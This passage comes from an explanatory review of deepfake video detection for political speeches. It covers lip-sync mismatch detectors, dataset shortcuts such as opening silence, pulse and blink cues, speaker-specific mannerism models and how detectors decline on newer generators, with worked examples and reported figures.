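| Sound and lips in step | 3 | 1 and 1 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
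| Sound unrelated to the lips | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| Sound one frame out of step | 1 | 3 and 1 | 0.11 | 2.24 |

A video gets a high mismatch score when its sound consistently fits its frames poorly. But lip-sync programs are often trained on a very similar measure, so a good one produces mouth movements that get a low score.

*Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* looks for mismatches that remain after this training. Zong, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the speech in real clips of people talking, using either another person's voice or a different recording of the same person. In some fakes they left the original mouth alone, and in others they regenerated it with Wav2Lip. Using the same person's voice removes an easy clue, because the voice still matches the face.

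The C-MIND detector compares the sound and the mouth at every moment, then combines the results into one verdict. For each moment, it joins a(t) and v(t), the lists of numbers describing the sound and the mouth, with their number-by-number product and absolute difference. A simpler version that summarised the whole soundtrack and the whole mouth sequence before comparing them caught only about 6% of the fakes with replaced sound and an untouched mouth. C-MIND caught about 96% of those fakes and 93 to 95% of the Wav2Lip fakes, and correctly identified 99% of the real clips as real. It caught 82.8% of fakes from VideoReTalking, a lip-sync program absent from its training.

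### Comparing two transcripts

A mismatch score does not tell a viewer which words are in doubt. Comparing transcripts does. One program turns the soundtrack into text, a second reads the lips from the silent picture, and a third measures how far the two texts differ. Koutlis and Papadopoulos (2024), in *DiMoDif*, divide the edit distance between the texts by their combined length:

d = edits / (length of text A + length of text B)

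If the edits are the characters one must delete and insert to turn one text into the other, d ranges from 0% for identical texts to 100% for texts with no characters in common. For example, a clip's soundtrack might contain the sentence "we will sign the deal", which has 21 characters including spaces.

| Text read from the lips | What happened | Edits | Combined length | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
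| we will find the deal | Genuine clip, lip-reading error | 4 | 42 | 9.5% |
| we will not sign the deal | Editor removed "not" from the sound | 4 | 46 | 8.7% |
| thank you all | Editor replaced the whole sentence | 24 | 34 | 70.6% |

The measure easily detects the wholesale replacement, but the edit that reverses the speaker's meaning scores lower than an innocent misreading. In a speech of 1,000 characters, the missing "not" would give a distance of about 0.2%. The last two rows also assume that the editor did not change the mouth. If a generator redraws the mouth to fit the new sound, a lip-reader should recover roughly the new words, and any remaining difference comes from flaws in the generated lips.

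Koutlis and Papadopoulos measured how well d alone separates real from fake videos. Its AUC was 93.3% on FakeAVCeleb, a collection of celebrity clips whose fakes are altered throughout. It was 77.8% on LAV-DF, where only parts of each clip are fake, and 62.8% on AV-Deepfake1M, where the altered parts are on average half as long as in LAV-DF. DiMoDif therefore compares the internal features of the two speech-recognition programs frame by frame, before they become text. Its AUCs on the three collections were 99.7%, 99.8% and 96.3%.

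Those scores come from testing the detector on the kinds of fake it was trained on. After training on FakeAVCeleb, it had an AUC of 54.0% on AV-Deepfake1M. It also scored only 51.6% on FakeAVCeleb clips that combine real video with a cloned voice, probably because the cloned voice speaks the original words.

Datta, Jia and Lyu (2026) point out in *LoCC* that synchrony checks become unreliable when the altered stretch is too brief to reveal a mismatch or when the sound is noisy. Their detector ignores the sound and uses a diffusion model trained on real mouths to predict each mouth frame from the one before and the one after. A regenerated frame tends to differ more from its prediction than a real one, so the detector can mark suspicious moments as well as score the whole clip. After training on FakeAVCeleb, it had an AUC of 98% on Korean-language fakes from a different collection.

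### Lips against head movement

People move their heads when they talk, and the movements tend to follow the rhythm of the words. LipDA, a detector built by She and colleagues, relies on this link. Lip-sync programs fit the mouth tightly to the sound but get the head movement from somewhere else. Wav2Lip keeps the movement from the original footage, where the person was saying something different. Other programs generate it separately from the lips or copy it from a video of another person.

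LipDA takes five consecutive frames at a time. One network turns the images of the mouth into a list of numbers, and a second turns the positions of 468 points on the face into a list of the same length. If D is the squared distance between the lists, the training penalty is D for a real clip and the larger of γ − D and 0 for a fake one, where γ is a fixed margin. With γ = 1 and D = 0.3, the penalty would be 0.3 for a real clip and 0.7 for a fake one, while a fake with D = 1.4 would have no penalty. Training therefore pulls the lists together for real clips and pushes them apart for fakes. A small classifier then turns the pair of lists into a score.

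She and colleagues made 16,000 fakes with 15 generators and trained LipDA on part of this collection. The version that uses no sound had an AUC of 97.8% on the rest of the collection, and 99.6% and 98.7% on two collections from other groups. Its average AUC across the three was 98.7%, compared with 91.0% for the best rival, SpeechForensics, which compares the lips with the sound. A version of LipDA that also uses sound was right 84.6% to 95.5% of the time on fakes from three generators absent from its training.

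It is less clear that LipDA works for the reason its designers give. At 25 frames a second, five frames last a fifth of a second, which is too short for a full nod. LipDA also had an AUC of 91.9% on the face swaps in Celeb-DF, although a face swap takes both the head movement and the mouth movement from one real person, so the link between them should survive. One of its networks receives the mouth pixels, so LipDA may be learning how generators draw lips as well as how lips and head move together. The face positions do matter, since removing them cut accuracy on one collection from 97.9% to 74.8%.

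The detector does worse on people who keep still, look down for long periods or have part of the face covered. A politician reading a prepared statement from paper may keep still and look down for long periods.

### The movement of the lips alone

Chen and Xu (2026), in *LADDER*, discard the picture as well as the sound. Their detector keeps only the vertical positions of 64 points around the mouth in each frame. Real and generated lips may travel equally far and still move differently, as two short sequences of positions show:

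- Smooth: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4
- Jittery: 0, 2, 1, 4, 3

Both sequences contain the same five positions, so they have the same amount of movement, measured by the spread of the positions. The changes from frame to frame are 1, 1, 1, 1 in the first and 2, −1, 3, −1 in the second. Repeating the subtraction twice more gives 0, 0 for the first and 7, −8 for the second. These third differences measure jerkiness.

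Chen and Xu found that the amount of mouth movement is an unreliable sign of a fake across generators. Wav2Lip moved the mouth 1.39 times as much as real speakers did, while IP-LAP moved it only 0.69 times as much. A detector that learned to flag excess movement would classify IP-LAP's fakes as real. The ratio of jerkiness to movement was more consistent, and was higher than in real videos for all five generators they measured, including 38% higher for IP-LAP.

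LADDER adds two scores, one of which comes from a small trained network. The other needs no training on fakes and measures how far the jerkiness ratios lie above their average in real videos. The trained network had an AUC of 98.2% on lightly compressed fakes from Wav2Lip, which it was trained on, but only 63.8% on IP-LAP, which it was not. The untrained score had an AUC of 64.6% on the Wav2Lip fakes and 91.9% on IP-LAP. The combined score averaged 91.7% over five generators. LIPINC-V2, which uses the pixels of the mouth, reached 94.3% on the same clean videos, but strong blur reduced it to 82.1% and LADDER to 88.7%. Heavy compression reduced both to about 73%.

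Across seven languages, LADDER's AUC averaged 85.0%, from 79.8% in Russian to 96.0% in Japanese. A threshold set to flag 1% of real videos in the training material would have flagged between 35% and 78% of the real videos in those languages. Adjusting the threshold with 20 local real videos reduced this to 3.5% or less, but a strict threshold misses most of the harder fakes. With 50 real videos for adjustment, LADDER caught 13% of the fakes from one recent generator and 2% of those from IP-LAP.

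### Loudness and distance

A mouth that is turned away or blurred by movement gives none of these methods much to work with. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Aware Deepfake Detection via Distance-Speech Consistency*, use a cue that does not depend on the lips. The intensity of sound falls with the square of the distance from its source:

I = P / (4πd²)

If a speaker walks from one metre away to two metres, the intensity of the direct sound of the voice drops to a quarter, or by about 6 decibels. Phones adjust their recording volume automatically, so the raw level is unreliable. The method therefore uses two ratios that should fall as the distance grows: speech energy divided by background noise, and the sound that arrives within 50 milliseconds divided by the echo that arrives later.

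Their program separates the voice from the noise, uses the picture to estimate the speaker's distance, and groups moments of the video by that distance. Within each group, it computes how widely the two ratios vary and how irregular their values are. A small network then uses these statistics to classify the clip. At any one distance, the ratios should vary less in a real recording than in a fake.

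On 40 clips chosen because the speaker moves, the detector had an AUC of 74.5%, compared with 51.0% and 55.2% for two detectors that rely on lip synchrony. The figure is imprecise with so few clips; if half of them were fake, a 95% interval would run from roughly 59% to 90%. On 330 clips with mostly still speakers, the detector scored 65.1% and the better lip-sync detector 78.2%. Averaging the scores of these two gave 79.7%, so the cue adds a little to a lip-based method.

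Comparing the sound with the speaker's apparent distance from the camera works poorly for formal speeches. The comparison relies on the microphone being near the camera, but a politician at a podium speaks into a microphone a few centimetres away while the camera stands at the back of the room. The sound then carries no information about the distance in the picture. The method is better suited to a phone video of a candidate walking through a crowd, because the phone's microphone is close to its camera.

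### Silence at the start of the fakes

A detector can score highly on fakes with altered sound without detecting any mismatch between the mouth and the voice. Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues (2025) found in *Circumventing Shortcuts in Audio-visual Deepfake Detection Datasets with Unsupervised Learning* that fake videos in two of the most widely used collections, FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M, begin with a very short silence that the real videos lack. A program could therefore tell real from fake almost perfectly by checking only the first few milliseconds of sound.

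Klemt, Segna and Rohrbach (2025), in *DeepFake Doctor*, then looked for the silence in the different types of fake in FakeAVCeleb and found it in every type that contains a generated voice. To find out whether detectors use it, they trained a simple detector on sound and picture, then tested it on the full videos and again with the opening silence cut off. The cut would hardly affect a detector that relied on the lips. The table combines one of their results with figures for two other detectors from Wei (2026), *Generalizing Video DeepFake Detection by Self-generated Audio-visual Pseudo-fakes*.

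| Detector and test | AUC on full videos | AUC without the opening silence |
|---|---|---|
| Klemt and colleagues' detector, real picture with cloned voice | 99.98% | 53.7% |
| The same detector, trained on clips with random starting points | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| MRDF-CE, AV-Deepfake1M | 97.8% | 50.1% |
| AVH-Align with labelled fakes in training, AV-Deepfake1M | 100.0% | 83.1% |

The first detector fell from nearly perfect to little better than guessing, and so did MRDF-CE, which Wei retrained for the second test. The remedy in the second row is to start each training clip at a random point in the video, which usually leaves out the opening silence, so the detector has to learn something else.

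The direction of such a shortcut depends on how the collection was assembled. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) reports that in a well-known 2019 collection of real and fake voices, the real recordings had longer silences at the start and end. A detector that learned "silence means fake" from FakeAVCeleb would mistake those real recordings for fakes.

Frame rate can mislead in the same way. Chen and Xu found that in a multilingual collection, the share of French videos running at 30 frames a second was 36 percentage points higher among the real videos than among the fakes. For Russian videos, it was 77 points higher among the fakes. Before they converted everything to 25 frames a second, the correlation between this difference and their detector's performance across languages was 0.69. After the conversion, the correlation for the trained network was 0.22.

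### Training on mismatches made from real video

Some detectors train only on real videos, so they cannot learn to detect fakes by their opening silence. They learn how sound and lips fit together and flag whatever departs from that. With the opening silence removed, three such detectors had AUCs between 84.7% and 98.8% on FakeAVCeleb, so mismatch is a real cue there. On AV-Deepfake1M, where the edits are much shorter, their AUCs ranged from 54.3% to 83.5%.

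Wei keeps the training free of deepfakes but adds artificial mistakes, much as self-blended images do for seams. The method makes three kinds of false example from a real clip:

1. For between half a second and a second and a half, it replaces the face with the same face from two frames earlier or later, and leaves the sound alone.
2. For part of the clip, it shifts the sound by 20 to 50 milliseconds and leaves the picture alone.
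3. It replaces one frame, together with its sound, by a similar-looking one from half a second to a second away. Sound and lips still agree, but each now contains a small jump.

The network learned from 50,000 real clips and these altered copies. It averaged an AUC of 94.9% on FakeAVCeleb, AV-Deepfake1M and AVLips with the opening silence removed, against 88.2% for AVH-Align trained only on real videos. Leaving out the shifted faces lowered the average to 81.2%, whereas leaving out the shifted sound lowered it only to 94.2%. The jumps mattered mostly on AV-Deepfake1M, where the score fell from 89.2% to 79.5% without them. Shifting the face by three frames gave a lower average than shifting it by two, probably because good fakes do not contain such obvious mistakes.

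### Dubbing, delayed streams and joint generation

Honest dubbing can also produce a mismatch between the mouth and the voice. When a broadcaster lays an interpreter's English voice over a speech in Ukrainian, the sound and the lips do not match for almost the whole clip. The synchrony score should be very poor and the two transcripts should have little in common, even though the picture is unaltered and the broadcaster is open about the dubbing. Film studios can also use lip-sync programs to make the mouth fit dubbed speech, which Datta and colleagues count among the useful applications. A politician's office could translate an address this way with the speaker's consent. The new clip would match well despite its synthetic mouth, so a mismatch detector would tend to flag the unaltered picture and pass the altered one. Such a detector also cannot check an AI voice-over on real footage when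 the speaker is off screen, because there is no mouth to compare with the voice.

In livestreams, the sound often runs slightly ahead of or behind the picture. A program can correct a constant delay by sliding the whole soundtrack a few frames each way and keeping the best match, but this does not correct a delay that changes as the connection falters. Koutlis and Papadopoulos warn that misaligned sound in real footage may weaken their detector. Wei's detector learns to treat a temporary shift of 50 milliseconds, little more than one frame, as a sign of forgery, and an unstable connection can easily produce a larger shift. LipDA is less vulnerable because its main cue is in the picture, and shifting the sound hardly affected its results. Dropped frames could still disrupt methods that measure movement, since a missing frame makes the lips appear to jump.

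Better generators may remove the mismatch. AVH-Align had an AUC of 94.6% on FakeAVCeleb once the opening silence was removed, but only 28.5% on TalkingHeadBench, which has newer diffusion-based fakes. An AUC that low means the detector usually scored the fakes as better matched to their sound than the real videos. Some of the real videos there have variable sound, which may have made them seem less well matched. Wei's detector, which trains on subtler errors, reached 77.8%.

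Some video models now generate picture and sound together. LipDA is based on the expectation that lips and head will disagree in a fake because existing programs control them separately, but a model that generates the whole person and the voice in one process need not produce that disagreement. Such a model may still get echo or loudness wrong as a person walks away, unless it has learned those patterns from its training videos. The datasets in these studies consist mainly of lip-sync, talking-head and face-swap fakes, so the detectors' scores on them give little guidance on how they would do on jointly generated speeches.

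## Signs of the living person: blinking, pulse and mannerisms

Some detectors look for blinking, the pulse of blood under the skin, and habits of movement that differ from one speaker to the next. These signs come from the person on screen, whereas seams, spectral patterns and lip errors come from the way a program makes a fake. A fake shows signs of the person only if the generator has learned them or copied them from real footage.

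### Blinking

People at rest blink about 17 times a minute, and each blink lasts between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds. Faces in the first deepfakes rarely blinked, and Li, Chang and Lyu (2018), in *In Ictu Oculi*, traced the fault to the photographs used to train the generators. They estimated that about 7.5% of photographs taken at random moments would show closed eyes. The share online is much lower because people seldom post such pictures, so a generator trained on online photographs has few examples of closed eyes.

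Their detector aligns the face in every frame, cuts out each eye and estimates whether it is open or closed. The network also uses earlier frames, which helps when a single frame is ambiguous. On ten real videos it had an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.79 for a simple ratio of the eye's height to its width. These scores measure how well each method tells open eyes from closed ones, not how well it detects fakes. To try the idea on fakes, Li and colleagues made 49 face swaps. The paper shows a real speaker who blinks within six seconds beside a fake one who does not, but it gives no detection rate. Lyu, in *detecting deepfake videos in the blink of an eye*, an article for general readers, put the rate above 95%.

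Blinking was never a strong cue in short clips of speeches. Li and colleagues cite a rate of 26 blinks a minute in conversation but about 4.5 while reading, and they note that politicians on camera are often reading. If blinks came at random moments, a ten-second clip would contain no blink about 1% of the time in conversation (e^(−26/6)) and 47% of the time while reading (e^(−4.5/6)). A lip-sync fake would also pass a blink test, because it keeps the speaker's own eyes.

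Lyu warned in the same article that forgers could add blinking by training their models on pictures of closed eyes or on video, and they did so within a few years. The University at Buffalo's *How to stop AI deepfakes from sinking society — and science* (2023) describes faulty blinking as a problem that generators have since fixed.

### Reading a pulse from skin colour

Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the skin of the face. Blood absorbs more light than the tissue around it, so the skin darkens very slightly and then recovers. Remote photoplethysmography measures this change with an ordinary camera. The change is often smaller than one step on the 0 to 255 brightness scale that video files use. A program can measure it by averaging thousands of pixels, because the random noise in individual pixels largely cancels out.

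*High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* (2025), a study by researchers at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and Humboldt University in Berlin, uses the following steps:

1. The program finds landmarks on the face in each frame and divides the face into 918 triangles. It moves every triangle to a fixed position, so that the same patch of cheek always fills the same pixels even if the person moves.
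2. It averages the red, green and blue values over the face, which gives three numbers for each frame.
3. It combines the three numbers into one, in proportions that largely cancel changes in the lighting and keep changes in blood volume.
4. It keeps only the variation between 0.7 and 3 cycles a second, which corresponds to 42 to 180 heartbeats a minute.
5. It takes ten seconds of this signal and uses a Fourier transform to find how strong each frequency is.
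6. It does the same for two patches of background and subtracts the result, so that flicker from lamps or compression does not pass for a pulse.

The highest remaining peak gives the heart rate, so a peak at 1.2 cycles a second means 72 beats a minute. When the researchers compared the results with a heart monitor, the errors had a standard deviation of 1.39 beats a minute for ten-second windows and 4.15 for five-second windows, so the method is poorly suited to very short clips.

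### How FakeCatcher used the pulse

One heart supplies blood to the whole face, so the colour of the left cheek, right cheek and nose should vary together in a real video. In *FakeCatcher*, Ciftci, Demir and Yin (2019) expected generators to disturb this agreement, and built a detector that measures it without calculating a heart rate. The detector extracts two signals from each cheek and from the middle of the face. One uses only the green channel, which is less affected by compression, and the other uses colour differences, which are less affected by changes in lighting.

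In the easiest test, the program received a real video and a fake made from it, and it picked the real one in 99.39% of the pairs in a test set of 150. But journalists rarely have the original, and judging one video at a time was much harder. A conventional classifier based on similar measurements was right for 82.55% of videos.

The final version of FakeCatcher converts the signals into an image, which a small neural network classifies. The image records the colour signal from 32 small regions in the middle of the face over 128 frames, along with the strength of each frequency in each region. This version was 94.65% accurate on FaceForensics++, 91.50% on Celeb-DF and 91.07% on 142 videos that Ciftci and colleagues gathered from the internet. On Celeb-DF it recognised 99.41% of the fakes but wrongly flagged 23.60% of the real celebrity videos. Ciftci and colleagues attribute this to head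 movement, lighting and a training set with more than six fakes for every real video.

Another of their experiments raises doubts about whether the pulse is what separates real from fake. They repeated the comparison of pairs on a larger set, keeping only one frequency band at a time.

| Cycles per second | Equivalent heartbeats per minute | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.05 | below 63 | 80.58% |
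| 1.05 to 3.04 | 63 to 182 | 88.51% |
| 3.04 to 4.68 | 182 to 281 | 88.21% |
| 4.68 to 15 | 281 to 900 | 94.92% |
| All of these | | 95.15% |

The most useful frequency band lies far above any human heart rate, so FakeCatcher was probably detecting flicker and noise from the generator as much as a missing heartbeat. Ciftci and colleagues say that variation a heart-rate program would discard as noise can help expose a fake. Their results therefore did not establish that deepfakes have no pulse.

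### A pulse inherited from the driving video

The Berlin researchers tested that assumption. They filmed 12 people in a studio, some of them wearing heart sensors, and made 858 face swaps from the recordings with autoencoders. They made another 32 with DeepFaceLive, a free program that swaps faces in real time. Each fake follows a driving video, the recording that supplies the head movement and expressions.

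The fakes had a measurable pulse. The heart rate measured from the video differed from the sensor reading by an average of 1.80 beats a minute for the genuine videos, 1.85 for the autoencoder swaps and 3.24 for the DeepFaceLive swaps. The pulse signal in each fake also tended to follow the signal in its driving video, with a median correlation of 0.55 for the autoencoder swaps and 0.89 for DeepFaceLive. Nobody had programmed the fakes to have a heartbeat, so the slight changes in skin colour evidently carry over from the driving video with the expression and lighting.

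The copied pulse is weaker than the original. In one studio recording, the pulse of about 59 beats a minute was twice as strong as a background flicker at 150 cycles a minute. In the fake made from that recording, the two were about equally strong, so a program that did not subtract the background could have mistaken the flicker for the pulse. For the older fakes in FaceForensics++, correlations ranged erratically from −0.23 to 0.91. *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* suggests that earlier researchers missed the pulse in deepfakes partly because they used low-quality videos.

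A face swap of a president can show the pulse of the actor who drove it. A lip-sync fake should show the president's own pulse, because the cheeks and forehead come from real footage. A clip generated from text has no living driver, but the Berlin study did not test such clips. Even if they had no pulse, a missing pulse would be weak evidence of a fake, because compression can also erase the pulse from a genuine recording.

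The way blood moves across the face may remain a useful cue. The pulse reaches different parts of the skin at different times and with different strengths, in a pattern that follows the blood vessels. A face swap might copy the overall rhythm but get this pattern wrong. In a preliminary experiment, the Berlin researchers trained a network on maps of the local signal from some of their studio videos, and it reached an AUC of 87.4%.

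The volunteers were filmed in unusually good conditions, seated in even white light and recorded at 2448 × 2048 pixels. The researchers also expect forgers to try imitating blood flow. Local blood flow is therefore a plausible cue for high-quality footage, but there is little reason yet to rely on it for a speech copied from social media.

### A model of one speaker's habits

Another approach is to check whether the person in a video moves like the public figure they appear to be. Agarwal, Farid and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes*, modeled how individual leaders' facial expressions and head movements go together when they speak. Barack Obama, for example, tends to tilt his head up when he smiles and down when he frowns. An actor whose movements drive a fake of Obama has different habits, so the fake should show Obama's face without his usual pairing of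 expressions and head movements.

The strength of such a link is a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Suppose a program measures head tilt and smile in four frames:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Correlation with head tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head tilt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| Smile, real speaker | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Smile, impostor | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.32 |

Both people smile the same amount, since their four smile values are the same in a different order. Only the timing of their smiles relative to their head movements differs.

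Boháček and Farid extended the method to Zelenskyy's hands and voice. Their program divides a video into overlapping segments of ten seconds and takes 40 measurements in each:

- 20 from the face: the strength of 16 muscle movements (such as raising the inner brow), two angles of head rotation, and the width and opening of the mouth.
- 12 from the arms: the horizontal and vertical positions of both shoulders, elbows and wrists, scaled to the size of the head so that the distance to the camera matters less.
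- 8 from the voice, which summarise the shape of the sound's spectrum.

The method then correlates each of the 40 measurements with every other, which gives 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 correlations for each segment. One of the most distinctive for Zelenskyy is between the right elbow and the right shoulder, because he tends to gesture with his left arm and let the right one hang. Another reflects his smile, which turns up slightly on the right and down on the left.

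The classifier learns only from authentic footage of Zelenskyy, so it needs no deepfakes. It is a one-class support vector machine, which in effect draws a boundary around the genuine segments and rejects whatever falls outside. For a new segment x, a machine of this type computes

f(x) = Σ αᵢ · exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) − ρ

Each xᵢ is a genuine training segment with a weight αᵢ, and ‖x − xᵢ‖ is its distance from the new segment x across all 780 numbers. Each term is large when the two segments are alike and shrinks towards zero as they differ more, at a rate set by γ. The sum must reach ρ for the new segment to be accepted as genuine.

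The training material was 506 minutes of Zelenskyy in four settings: public addresses, press briefings, a bunker and an armchair interview. The stand-ins for impostors were 57 minutes of seven other leaders, including Joe Biden, Angela Merkel and Vladimir Putin, and 63 minutes of 250 other people from FaceForensics++. The data also included two minutes of lip-sync fakes commissioned from a company and the one-minute surrender video. The table shows the share of segments that the program correctly rejected when it was set to pass 99% of genuine ones.

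| Measurements used | Seven other leaders | Commissioned lip-sync fakes | Surrender video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 93.5% | 16.7% | 86.2% |
| Arms | 61.0% | 8.3% | 24.4% |
| Voice | 41.3% | 34.6% | 99.7% |
| Face and arms | 100% | 95.1% | 100% |
| Face and voice | 99.8% | 94.2% | 100% |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Face measurements and arm measurements each did badly on the lip-sync fakes, but together they caught 95% of them. The face measurements give 190 pairs to correlate and the arm measurements give 66. Combining them adds 240 pairs that link the face to the arms, and these could expose a lip-sync fake because a regenerated mouth may no longer move in step with the hands. No small group of correlations was enough. Classifiers given ten randomly chosen correlations had a median accuracy of 2.4%, and accuracy reached 99.5% only with about 400.

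The perfect scores in the last row should be treated with caution. Boháček and Farid cut the 506 minutes into 157,746 segments, each starting about a fifth of a second after the one before and sharing about 98% of its content. They then divided the segments at random between training and testing, so almost every genuine test segment had a near-copy in the training set. The program may therefore reject more genuine footage when Zelenskyy gives a new speech in a new place. The fakes are also limited, totaling three minutes from two sources.

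If the program wrongly rejects 1% of genuine segments and its errors are independent, it would have a 45% chance of rejecting at least one of the 60 separate segments in a genuine ten-minute address (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). A single failed segment therefore does not prove that a long video is fake.

### Detectors that need only reference videos

A separate model for each politician takes a lot of footage and work. Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues (2026), in *CUPID*, contrast this with newer detectors, which learn from many people how individuals differ and need authentic videos of the politician only when someone wants to check a clip. CUPID relies on how the face looks and ignores how it moves. It maps the colours of the face onto a standard flat image, in which the tip of the nose, for instance, is always in the same place. It then compares this image with those made from the authentic videos and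 can mark the regions that differ most.

In *MOTIF*, Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues (2026) describe a second movement-based detector, published in October. It fits a three-dimensional model of a face to every frame and records 150 numbers: 80 for the shape of the face, 64 for its expression, and six for the angle and position of the head. A network converts each three-second stretch into a short list of numbers. The network was trained on interviews with more than 5,000 people to give similar lists to different videos of the same person and different lists to videos of different people.

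To check a clip, MOTIF finds the highest similarity S between any stretch of it and any stretch of the reference videos. It also scores each reference video against the others, which shows how similar the person's genuine videos usually are. If μ is the average of those scores and σ their standard deviation, the result is

z = (S − μ) / σ

Suppose a senator's genuine videos score 0.80 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04. A questioned clip that scores 0.68 would be three standard deviations below that average (z = −3), far outside the senator's usual range.

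To find out which part of the description accounts for the network's accuracy, the researchers trained versions on face shape alone, on expression and head position alone, and on both. For each, they compared using the full sequence of frames with using a simple average over time. The six versions differed by less than two points of AUC. Face shape alone gave almost the full accuracy, and the order of the movements added only a little.

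*Beyond Appearance* (2025) identified people from the positions of joints across their whole body during conversation, with 95.74% accuracy from posture in single frames, 93.90% from movement over time and 98.03% from both. Programs that seem to recognise mannerisms may therefore depend largely on a person's build and sitting posture.

Build and posture don't help detect lip-sync fakes, so MOTIF has a second branch that tracks 968 points on the lips and subtracts their average position, leaving only the movement. The lip branch helped most where the 150 numbers were weakest. With both branches, MOTIF did better than two earlier reference-based detectors, ID-Reveal and POI-Forensics, on all four collections in the study and on every kind of fake in them.

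### Where person-specific models fail

Boháček and Farid found that a model like theirs, which learns one person's mannerisms, needs at least eight hours of authentic video. A program can collect that much footage of a head of state from a few websites in an afternoon, but there may not be that much usable footage of a regional minister or a parliamentary candidate.

Habits also change with the setting. In an earlier version of the work, Boháček and Farid pointed out that a leader may be more formal in a public address than in an unscripted interview, so a model built from one may fit the other badly. They therefore used four settings. Close-ups hide the arms, and without the 12 arm measurements, 378 of the 780 correlations remain. Age, illness or an injured shoulder could also alter a person's movements, and the Zelenskyy study did not compare footage from different years. Anyone using such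 a model would need to keep adding recent recordings, or it might reject a genuine speech because the speaker's movements have changed.

The method is weakest when the movement in a fake is the politician's own. Lip-sync fakes come close to this. A forger could go further and animate a politician's face with movements from another recording of the same politician, so that the head, brows and smile would all match the model. *Unveil the Mask* (2026) addresses the related task of identifying the person who drives an avatar, whatever face the avatar wears. The two main obstacles it names are that networks tend to recognise the visible face instead of the driver, and that each new generator alters the driver's movements in its own way. Even a perfect solution to this task would not flag a fake driven by the politician's own footage.

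Developers are also starting to build generators that copy a person's habits. In 2022 Boháček and Farid considered this unlikely for the time being, because programs then produced only one or a few frames at a time and could not reproduce patterns lasting ten seconds. That reasoning no longer holds, since current video models generate several seconds together. *Talk Like You* (2026) presents a talking-head generator designed to imitate a particular person's habitual lip movements.

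*BASE* (2026), a system for conversational avatars, does something similar for gestures. Its developers generated movement in the styles of 25 recorded speakers, using the same speech for all of them. From simple movement statistics, such as wrist speed, they could identify the imitated speaker 43% of the time, compared with 4% by chance. The imitation is far from exact, and neither system has been tested against a detector like Boháček and Farid's, but a forger no longer needs an actor who has studied the politician.

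Boháček and Farid chose not to release their classifier publicly, because forgers could use it to improve their fakes. They offered it to reputable news organisations and government agencies instead. This restriction makes the classifier harder to evade, but a local fact-checker cannot run the test without first getting access.

### The Claure recording

WITNESS, a human rights organisation, leads the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts. Wojciak and anlen (2025), in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, describe a recording in which the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure supposedly talked about his influence over the country's media. One team of experts cloned Claure's voice with AI and compared the clone with the recording.

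Experts can compare the recording with authentic samples of Claure's speech and with a clone of his voice, which shows how a machine's imitation of him sounds, including its faults. A recording that shares those faults is more likely to be synthetic. One without them could be genuine, but it could also come from a better cloning program. Wojciak and anlen explain the method without giving the team's verdict. They consider the method very informative, but add that it takes advanced skills and authentic speech samples, which may be hard to find for less prominent figures.

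Comparing a recording with a known voice can also show whether the speaker is a human impersonator, which a search for AI traces cannot. In Georgia, a leaked call seemed to show Archimandrite Dorote Yurashvili, a senior cleric, withdrawing his support for street protests. Fact-checkers wanted to know whether AI had produced the recording and whether the speaker was really Yurashvili.

People who know a speaker's language can sometimes supply this evidence without a trained model. When a recording attributed to the former Bolivian president Evo Morales reached the Response Force, a linguist and native Spanish speaker studied its rhythm and grammar and helped confirm that it was authentic. In several other cases, the experts did not know the local language or context and had to rely on the detection tools alone.

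## Why detectors trained on old fakes miss new ones

Experts who have only a tool's score depend on what the tool learned in training. Most detectors learned from fakes that alter a real face, like all the fakes in FaceForensics++. A network can tell such fakes from real clips by a seam, a blurred mouth or the smoothness of a regenerated cheek, without learning what camera footage looks like in general. It may therefore miss fakes from a new generator that leaves none of these traces.

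### What a real-or-fake detector stores

In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly detectors trained on old fakes start to miss new ones, using two versions of DeepSpeak, a collection of webcam videos of people talking. Version 1.1 contains lip-sync fakes and face swaps made with programs such as Wav2Lip and FaceFusion. Version 2.0, about six months newer, contains the same two kinds of fake made with different programs, plus avatars animated from a single still picture.

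A detector trained on version 1.1 had an AUC of 99.7% on new people in the same version and caught 98.7% of the fakes. On version 2.0, its AUC was 90.2%, and it caught 64.2% of the fakes and correctly labeled 95.8% of the real videos. Almost all of the added errors were new fakes that it labeled real. A detector trained on version 2.0 caught 97.8% of the version 1.1 fakes but labeled 24% of the version 1.1 real videos fake.

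The researchers then reduced the network's internal features to two numbers and plotted the results. The training had used only the labels "real" and "fake", yet the fakes formed separate groups according to the program that made them. The detector had in effect learned a set of traces for each program, and a new program may match none of them. The detector trained on version 1.1 was trained without avatars, and it placed them partly among the real videos and partly among the face swaps. Richings and colleagues call this weak evidence because it rests on a plot.

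Most of these traces were in single frames. On the harder task of naming the type of fake, a network that classified frames one by one had an AUC of 98.4%, and also using the order of the frames raised it only to 98.8%.

### Nine detectors on synthetic speakers

DeepSpeak's newer fakes still start from a real recording or photograph. The DF26 collection tests a larger change. Its 271 real clips show 100 people talking to the camera, 100 in studio interviews and 71 giving official statements. Shykula and colleagues discarded any clip with visible text or a second face, so that a caption or news ticker could not reveal whether a clip was real, and converted every clip to five seconds at 1280 × 720 pixels. The 2,420 fakes come from three open-source generators (Wan 2.2, HunyuanVideo 1.5 and LTX 2.3) and four commercial ones (Kling 3.0, Veo 3.1, Wan 2.6 and Grok Imagine 1.0), all released between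 July 2025 and March 2026.

The table compares the nine detectors' AUCs on DF26 and Celeb-DF++, a 2025 collection of face swaps, expression transfers and talking heads. Both collections were new to the detectors, which had all been trained on FaceForensics++.

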